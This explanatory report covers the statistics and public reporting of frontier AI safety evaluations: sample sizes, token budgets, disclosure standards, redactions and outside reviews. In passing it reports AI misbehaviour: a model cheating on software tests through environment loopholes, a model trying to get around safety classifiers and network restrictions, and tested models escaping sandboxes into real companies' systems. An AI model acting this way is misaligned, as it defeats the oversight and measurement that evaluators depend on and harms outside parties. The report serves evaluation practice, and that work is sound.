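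The number of people involved in an evaluation means little unless readers know what those people did. OpenAI reported that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release. They commented on real uses of the model, and the number doesn't show how many, if any, looked for dangerous abilities. By contrast, METR and Redwood needed only two researchers to find serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system.

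Hours can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. One A100 chip would need about 80 years to do that much computation. But an automated attacker can spend most of its time on small variations of an attack that has already failed, so a reader also needs to know how many different attacks it tried and how many worked.

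A test with many tasks may have only a few that are still informative. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of its hacking tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Once a model reliably solves the longest tasks, running the easier ones again adds effort but almost no information about the limits of its ability.

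Task counts also need a description of the tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own coding work. This large sample of ordinary use can help show whether the model misbehaves unprompted, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do for an attacker.

Elicitation is the hardest kind of effort to measure. When Claude Opus 5 failed some biology experiments, Anthropic attributed this partly to the model checking its own work unproductively and misjudging the scope of tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, replied that no smart user would let a model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study costing $10,000 without trying to fix the problem or starting again. His objection applies to any expensive test that testers run only once, because even a long run can include almost no elicitation.

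### When testers never see the behaviour

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get a model to do something dangerous, and all of them fail. This doesn't prove that the model can't do it, but it does limit how often the model is likely to succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

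*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. After 100 failures and no successes, the bound is about 3%, because a model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of 100-attempt tests.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
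|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bounds for small numbers matter because many agent tests are small. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that recent models had five attempts at each of its shorter hacking tasks. By these bounds, a model that failed a task all five times could still have a success rate of up to 45% on it.

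Testers can also use the formula to plan a test. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once, they need 299 attempts. Some unwanted behaviour is much rarer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored during internal use. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test with 1,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of catching the behaviour. Monitoring a model in use can find faults this rare that a test before release would probably miss.

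A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. At 3% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, reports that the average long attempt at a hacking task cost about $10. At that price, 100 attempts would cost roughly $1,000. A 3% bound is much more reassuring when each failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work or alerts the victim.

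### Why repeated attempts count for less

The bound assumes that attempts are independent, but ten attempts at one task usually aren't. A model that doesn't know a necessary fact will fail all ten times for the same reason. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts the repeats are worth:

effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of attempts per task, and *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. An *r* of 0 means those attempts are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means they all have the same result. If *r* is 0.5, thirty tasks tried ten times each make 300 attempts but count as about 55 independent ones.

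| Correlation (*r*) | Effective attempts out of 300 | Upper bound if all failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Repeating the same tasks more times soon adds little. With *r* = 0.5, trying each of the thirty tasks 100 times would raise the effective number only from 55 to 59, and no number of repeats could raise it above 60. Adding ten new tasks, with ten attempts each, would raise it to 73 with far fewer attempts.

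When a model succeeds on some attempts, testers can estimate *r* by checking whether the successes cluster in a few tasks. When every attempt fails, the results contain no information about *r*, so testers have to assume a value. They could use an estimate from a stronger model's results on the same tasks, or publish the bound for several values. The most cautious choice is *r* = 1, which counts each task once.

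Some attempts should not count toward the size of an evaluation, because the model never tried the task. SecureBio reported that the models Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. If a model refuses 90% of 300 questions, the testers have only 30 answers from which to judge its knowledge.

A bound calculated from the number of attempts applies only to attempts like those the testers made, with the same kinds of task, prompts and tools. If testers only ask for dangerous instructions directly, readers can't infer from 300 refusals how often a disguised request would work. A list of the methods tried is therefore as important as the number of attempts.

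### The UK institute's network attacks

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a long attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
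|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The counts come from AISI, and the intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Three complete attacks are enough to show that a model can do it, and the early Mythos Preview was the first to do so. But ten runs measure its reliability very roughly, and its true success rate could be anywhere from one in nine to better than one in two.

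The later version completed twice as many attacks, but that alone doesn't show that it was better. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Stronger evidence comes from AISI's other simulated network, an industrial system called Cooling Tower, which the later version completed in 3 of 10 runs and the early version never completed.

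Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how people who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 reached different conclusions because some benchmark results came from the early version and others from the much stronger April version. Pooling AISI's results as 9 of 20 would be a similar mistake, because the resulting interval would be narrower but would describe neither snapshot.

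The intervals also reflect only chance variation between runs on this network. Another hundred runs would measure the model's success rate on The Last Ones precisely but wouldn't show how it would do on a differently built network, and AISI had only two networks. Both were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on several simulated networks, found that results varied widely from run to run. Evaluators therefore need several networks and several runs on each.

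Counting partial progress gives more information from the same runs. The early Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Counting only complete attacks would not have shown how far Opus 4.6 got.

### How the token budget changes a result

AISI gave each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's paper, reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

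An evaluator with a billion tokens could make ten attempts of 100 million tokens each or a hundred attempts of 10 million. The early Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts of 100 million tokens. The hundred shorter attempts would look more thorough, but they would probably all fail, which would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3%. That bound would be correct for attempts of 10 million tokens but would badly understate what the model can do with 100 million.

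Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most dangerous ones. Unless the testers record how each run ended, nobody can tell whether a model failed because it could get no further or because it reached the limit.

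AISI found large effects on its shorter hacking tasks too:

- The model solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.
- The 80% time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.
- For models from the past year, the estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

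In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size means doubling the budget again. Single attempts are still inexpensive. AISI's most expensive run at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, and the average was $10. At that average, five attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $4,000, a small expense for a frontier developer. Newer models may cost more per token, and harder tasks need far larger budgets.

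Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who wants to save money. But a government attacking a valuable target might pay more, so testers who want to know a model's full ability should keep raising the budget until the success rate levels off.

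Researchers disagree about where extra tokens stop improving performance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two simulated networks and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, found that performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens in every period of model releases. AISI also saw scores level off on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A token limit that is generous for a question set may therefore be far too low for a network attack.

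Testers can check whether their budget was large enough by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 similarly shows how scores change with the amount of reasoning the model does.

### When the scoring rule matters more than effort

More attempts and larger budgets don't help if testers can't agree on what counts as a success. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same tasks and runs. On AISI's hacking tasks, multiplying the token budget by twenty made the time horizon only about seven times as long. The two suites measure different skills, but the comparison shows how much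 a scoring rule can affect a result.

Each of METR's three rules for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, treats the model as unable to do the task when it may only have preferred a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

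Running the test more times would have narrowed the interval for each scoring rule, but it wouldn't have shown which rule to use. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate doesn't include the uncertainty about scoring. A reader who saw only that interval would think the result was much more certain than it was, so it was better for METR to publish all three results.

Better tasks would have helped more than extra runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated partly by exploiting faults in the test environment, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator that sees a lot of cheating should therefore spend its remaining time closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks.

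### What a trial of 153 people could not rule out

Studies with human participants take far more effort per attempt, so they are usually small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a biology laboratory. This trial is probably the 2025 one whose transcripts SecureBio and RAND analysed. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and frontier models without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks with materials chosen to be safe. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

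Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. Even so, the main result, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, depends on nine people: 4 of 77 (5.2%) with the models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) without them.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but this doesn't show that the models gave no help. The completion rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6, from 6.6% to about 17%.

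The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants. A 90% chance of detecting that increase would take about 440 people per group, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages.

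Partial progress was again more informative than complete success. The group with the models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been.

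Even a much larger trial would have measured only how much these models helped these users. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because later models, better tools or more skilled users could produce different results.

A developer that plans an uplift trial can avoid part of this problem by first running a larger pilot, which would show how many novices succeed without help. It can then do a power analysis, which calculates how likely a study of a given size is to detect a given effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends power analysis for automated tests too. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), asks developers to publish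 the number of test items and runs along with the uncertainty in the results, which would let readers do the calculation themselves.

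## Writing the public report

Besides the number of tasks, runs and hours, readers need to know which danger the test was about, how the testers scored it, what would have counted as a bad result and who paid for the work. A developer that leaves this context out of its system card can make a weak test look as convincing as a strong one.

Three schemes set out what a report should contain. STREAM covers test methods in the most detail. Audit cards cover the circumstances in which the evaluators worked. Guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute also covers what evaluators should withhold.

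### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for question sets and other benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. The criteria fall into six groups:

1. **Threat relevance (three criteria).** The developer names the ability that the test measures and describes the threat: who the attacker is, what kind of weapon is involved and how a model could help. It gives the scores that would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and states whether it chose them before the test. It also prints a sample question and answer and explains whether they are typical.
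2. **Construction and grading (nine criteria).** The developer gives the number of questions, the answer format and any unusual scoring, and explains who wrote and checked the answer key. If people did the grading, it describes their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, it names the model, describes the instructions and reports whether anyone compared the grades with those of experts.
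3. **Elicitation (three criteria).** The developer identifies the snapshot and explains how it differs from the released model. It lists the model safeguards that were active and how hard the testers tried to get around them. It also describes the prompts, tools, further training and limits on computation.
4. **Performance (three criteria).** The developer reports the most relevant scores, usually the average and the best, with the uncertainty and the number of runs. The best score matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The developer also gives results under other conditions, such as with different tools.
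5. **Comparison with people (five criteria).** If people took the same test, the developer describes who they were, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. If nobody did, it explains why and offers another comparison.
6. **Interpretation (five criteria).** The developer states its conclusion and the evidence for it, and what evidence would have changed its mind. It predicts how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. It also discloses how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

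No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones.

All the information has to be in one document, because few readers will look up a separate paper for every test in a system card. If experts' scores appear only in the academic paper that introduced a test, the developer gets no credit for them.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test, so developers should not advertise a high STREAM score as evidence that their models are safe.

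### What audit cards and the Canadian guidance add

STREAM has no criterion for how the developer chose an outside evaluator or what it paid. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a short record of such circumstances, which can be a separate document or part of a system card. It has six features:

- **Who:** the evaluators' expertise and background.
- **What:** the goal and scope of the evaluation, whether anyone will repeat it, and which changes to the model would make the result out of date.
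- **How:** the procedure, and what the scores mean.
- **Access and resources:** what the evaluators could do with the model, and how much time, money and computation they had.
- **Integrity:** who selected the evaluators and who paid them.
- **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the methods, and how readers can ask for a correction.

For each feature, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

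Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0, 1 or 2 points. The average was 1.25 for "what" but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, and no report got full marks for access or integrity. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero for integrity. A zero doesn't mean that the evaluator had a conflict of interest; METR, for example, explains elsewhere that it takes no payment. But independence is a main reason for using an outside evaluator, and readers could not judge it from those reports.

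*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute, covers evaluations of every kind, by developers as well as outsiders. At a minimum, it calls for evaluators to disclose the purpose, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also calls for them to describe the kind of user they had in mind. A test in which the user makes a request only once, for example, is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker rephrases it hundreds of times.

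ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better.

The table compares the schemes' main requirements. A dash means that the item is not one of them.

| What readers learn | STREAM | Audit cards | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
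| Purpose, method and limitations | In great detail | Yes | Yes |
| How people did on the same test | Yes | – | – |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Yes | – | – |
| The evaluators' access, time and money | Partly | Yes | – |
| Conflicts of interest | – | Yes | Yes |
| What evaluators withheld from each audience | Partly | – | Yes |

A developer can use STREAM for each test and one audit card for each evaluator, since an evaluator's funding and access usually stay the same from test to test.

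The US government has also begun to write guidance, but only for automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance on 30 January 2026, including a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty. For example, a developer confuses two kinds of performance if it treats a model's score on 100 particular questions as the score the model would get on all questions of that kind.

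Templates make these schemes easier to follow. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form, and ISED points evaluators to a template from the US centre CAISI. ISED also warns that overly rigid formats can encourage gaming. A developer could fill in every blank and still leave out an unwelcome fact that the form doesn't cover.

### Three system cards from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, though only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

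OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one set of laboratory questions, but only 8 of 22 for another test. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. A report that combined the best example of each criterion from all the companies' reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met eight, so the companies could have improved their reports a lot by adopting each other's practices.

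None of the companies met the other seven criteria. They printed no sample questions, did not describe their elicitation in full, and did not state concretely what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

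Missing details can also lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In OpenAI's testing, o3 scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test, the same as the earlier model o1, so the newer model seemed no better. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Although OpenAI published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder version, it could have explained that the easier format might conceal differences between models.

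Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is much more worrying than a modest gain over the previous Gemini.

All three authors had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores describe reporting practice in spring 2025 rather than a failure to follow the standard.

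Those models are long out of date, and some reporting has improved. Reed and colleagues had urged OpenAI to be more open about the "indicative thresholds" it used internally. OpenAI's 2026 figures for GPT-Rosalind-6 included such a threshold, the refusal rate, and the score calculated with two ways of counting refusals. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI explained where the unpublished experiments in one test came from. These details meet at least part of STREAM's criteria on thresholds, refusals and test construction.

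Developers seem to have made less progress on explaining what would change their conclusions. For example, after Anthropic's expert trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz had to ask what feasibility score would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. The first version of STREAM isn't designed for trials with people, but this criterion is just as useful for them.

### What to disclose about test safeguards

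None of the three schemes includes test safeguards among its main requirements. STREAM and audit cards date from 2025, before developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies. The list below is therefore based on the incidents of 2026 rather than on a standard.

| Subject | What to disclose | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Every system the model could reach, what the prompt allowed, and who checked the isolation | Claude's prompts ruled out internet access, but the test environment was connected |
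| Model safeguards | Which refusals and classifiers were off, and in which runs | AISI combined open internet access with switched-off classifiers |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone or anything watched the runs live and could stop them | AISI relied on general security monitoring, which detected the problem three days after it began |
| Incidents | The number of actions outside the scope, the number of runs, and how and when the testers looked | Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs missed a fourth break-in |
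| Notification | Who told the victims, the authorities and the public, and when | Google told the public about its incidents only after a press report |
| Effect on the score | Whether the testers excluded runs in which the model left the test | OpenAI's models went online to look for answers |

The statement "No incidents occurred" is weak unless the testers explain how they searched for incidents. They should report whether they checked every run or only a sample, whether people or a program did the checking, and when the search ended. They should also give the number of runs along with the number of unsanctioned actions, as AISI's account does, so that readers can tell how often the model misbehaved.

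A report written in good faith can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic discovered its models' attacks on real companies months after the first attacks, so a system card published in between could honestly have listed no incidents. When developers later find something the card missed, they should add a dated correction to the original card, because people who return to it may never see a separate blog post.

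Testers can disclose most of this without helping an attacker. They can state that the model could escape through a shared service and withhold the technical details until someone has fixed the flaw. Victims may also prefer to stay anonymous.

### What to withhold, and from whom

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from a biology evaluation by who should see it.

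| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, participants' background, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and ways of increasing the model's abilities |
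| 3 | Those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test questions |

An item can move between tiers. The Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The Forum would normally name the models tested, but not if naming them would draw attention to an unreleased model that is unusually easy to misuse.

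The Forum's tiers conflict with STREAM on how much to publish about elicitation. STREAM asks developers to publish their prompts, tools and limits on computation in detail, apart from anything sensitive. The Forum puts most of this in Tier 2, although it admits that many experts would make it public. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and the general approach, such as giving the model tools. That is too little for a reader to judge whether a low score came from poor elicitation. The case for publishing the details is strong when the testers used only well-known techniques, since attackers can find those elsewhere.

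The Forum also recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks, or keeping them private. But Hong and colleagues published the design and results of their laboratory trial, which used safe tasks. Their example suggests that secrecy should depend on how dangerous the tasks are, not on the type of study.

ISED distinguishes three similar audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the developer. It would give the developer detailed findings about vulnerabilities, because only the developer can fix the model. The public would get a general description of the test that leaves out the attacks that worked.

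Who should see a test question depends on why it is secret. If the question would help someone make a weapon, the evaluator should keep it from the public but may be able to show it to the developer. If the worry is that future models will train on the question, the developer shouldn't see it either. The Forum's third tier puts private test questions in one category and lets model developers see them when they need them for a decision. An evaluator that wants to reuse its questions needs a stricter rule, like SecureBio's practice of keeping some tasks entirely to itself.

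ISED adds that withholding a few questions isn't enough. Developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions and train on those, so evaluators may have to withhold a large part of the set. They can still describe how they made and checked the questions, and publish an invented example.

### How to report a redaction

A reader who doesn't know that something is missing will assume that the report is complete. The person who writes the report should therefore mark every redaction and explain:

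- what kind of information is missing, and roughly how much
- why it is missing, for example because it could help an attacker or is a trade secret
- who asked for the redaction, and whether the evaluator agrees with it
- who outside the company has seen the full version
- whether the missing information affects the conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues include a sample answer with the dangerous details removed and a label in each gap describing what is missing, such as four steps of a laboratory procedure, totaling about 600 words. Readers can see how detailed the model's answer was without learning how to do anything dangerous.

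The effect on the conclusion needs a sentence of its own. Here are three invented examples:

- "The missing questions do not affect the conclusion. A government tester read all of them and obtained the same score."
- "The missing section weakens the conclusion, because readers cannot check whether the tested model had the same tools as the released one."
- "The evaluator did not see the missing data and cannot judge whether it would change the conclusion."

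Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for omitted sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government tester, and includes that party's statement about them in the report. The statement should name the material the party saw and the claim it confirms, because "AISI reviewed our evaluation" could mean that AISI reran the whole test or that it read a summary.

Finding someone to make such a statement may be difficult in the United States, where CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. An outside evaluator with the necessary clearance could make the statement instead.

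### When secrecy hides a bad result

The Forum's tiers depend partly on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness so that outsiders can check the claim. Both ideas are sensible, since a model that failed every task has no dangerous answers to leak. But together they mean that the public gets much more detail about reassuring results than about worrying ones.

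A developer can exploit this by calling an embarrassing result too dangerous to publish. Outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise, because the evidence would be in the withheld part of the report. Companies in other industries have hidden bad results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

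The best protection against selective reporting is to decide what to publish before anyone knows the results. Before testing starts, the developer can give an independent party a list of the planned tests, the score that would count as dangerous in each, and the details it intends to publish. The final report then includes an entry for every test on the list, even if the developer cancelled the test or withheld its result. The independent party can compare the report with the list and ask about any missing tests.

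A developer may have good reasons to publish less than it planned. For example, if a test revealed an unexpected way to make a weapon, publishing the planned details would be reckless. The developer should still publish whether the model crossed the threshold and say that it withheld more than planned. An attacker would learn little from this beyond what they could infer from a cautious developer's new restrictions.

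Separate reports by outside evaluators such as SecureBio also help, because readers can compare them with the developer's system card and notice if it leaves out a finding.

Databases of published results cannot solve this problem. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 project that collects such results in a common format, covers only what is in the public record. Someone could use it to notice that a developer has not reported a common test, but not to find out the result. It also includes no judgement of whether a score is good enough for a particular use.

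### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer's system card contains this sentence: "Model M was extensively tested by outside experts, who found no significant biological risk." It omits how many experts there were, what they tried, who paid them and what they would have considered significant. The following invented disclosure includes those details. Evaluator E is a fictional non-profit.

| Subject | Disclosure |
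|---|---|
| Size | Six testers, four of them with doctorates in microbiology or virology, worked 480 hours over 15 working days. They gave the model 40 tasks and ran each one ten times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. |
| Scope | The tasks measured whether the model could plan and correct long laboratory procedures with harmless organisms. They did not cover chemistry, the purchase of materials or help for novices in a real laboratory. |
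| Access | E tested the helpful-only snapshot of 3 March and could read its chain of thought, but could not fine-tune it. The developer released a later snapshot on 2 April, which E did not test. |
| Funding | The developer chose E and paid its costs, whatever the result. E did no other business with the developer. |
| Test safeguards | The model had no internet access, and E tried to break out of the sandbox before the first run. The developer had switched off its classifiers. An automatic monitor could stop any run. By 28 March, E had searched the records of all 400 runs and found no action outside the scope, so it had nobody to notify. |
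| Result | The model completed no task in 400 attempts and refused none. Five specialists without AI completed 62% of the tasks on average. |
| Uncertainty | The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 0.7% if all attempts were independent, and 7% if each task counts only once. |
| Redactions | E withheld the tasks to keep them out of training data. The developer also removed about 200 words on how the released snapshot differs from the tested one. E disagrees with that redaction, because readers need the passage to judge whether the result applies to the released model. |
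| Conclusion | E found no evidence that the tested snapshot could complete such procedures. Before the test, E had told the developer that success on four or more tasks would lead it to the opposite conclusion. |

The revised statement replaces "extensively" with the number of people, hours and attempts, which readers can compare with other evaluations. It keeps "outside experts" but adds their qualifications and the fact that the developer chose and paid for them. It drops "no significant biological risk" because 40 planning tasks cannot support such a broad claim.

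Readers of the rewritten version can also see a problem that was hidden in the original sentence. E tested a snapshot from March, and the developer removed the information readers would need to tell whether the April release was more capable. The developer could fix this by restoring the passage or asking E to repeat some of the tasks on the released model.

A system card needs a shorter version for readers who won't study a table. This version should include the most important weakness in the testing as well as the good news, for example: "Six outside testers, chosen and paid by the developer, saw no success in 400 attempts at 40 biology tasks. They did not test the released version, and a redaction prevents readers from judging how much it differs from the one tested."

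## Checking a developer's claims about its own testing

A system card can contain every detail that STREAM lists and still be wrong. Readers cannot tell from it whether the developer ran the tests as described, left out a bad result, or drew a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. To find out, someone outside the testing team has to examine the underlying test records.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

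Suppose a developer reports that ten experts tried to plan a biological attack with its model and all failed. A tester would run a new trial. A reviewer would ask for the experts' plans and instructions, check that there were ten experts, and assess whether their failure supports the developer's conclusion. An auditor would do all of this and also check whether the company followed its own rules, for example by finishing the trial before employees started using the model.

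*Frontier AI Auditing* gives a similar definition. In an audit, a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Most third-party assessments have fallen well short of this because they rely on public information and publicly available products. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026, went further by drawing on non-public material.

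### The steps of a review

1. **Obtain the unredacted report.** For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public could not see. A reviewer who has read the missing passages can tell readers whether they matter.

2. **Ask for the underlying evidence.** A report summarises its evidence, and mistakes can enter at that stage. For the next review, Anthropic supplied a supplement with the questions from a staff survey, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

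3. **Question the staff.** Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report. For the next review, a small METR team could talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. A reviewer can also ask a developer to confirm that it knows of nothing that would undermine a result. OpenAI answered such an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers are still the developer's word.

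4. **Assess the argument.** METR breaks the developer's case into its main claims. For each one, it judges whether the developer explained the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning holds, then says separately whether it agrees. This lets METR report that a developer reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. It calls a flaw "critical" only if the flaw would probably change the key conclusion.

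5. **Publish the agreement and the disagreement.** METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. It released one review of the report as it first received it and another that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It advises readers to use the first, so a correction doesn't erase the original mistake.

METR's four reviews in 2026 differed greatly in how much it saw.

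| Review | Subject | What METR used besides public evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Risk very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims are weak |
| May | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Supplement, survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations | Risk very low, but the report doesn't establish this |
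| October | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
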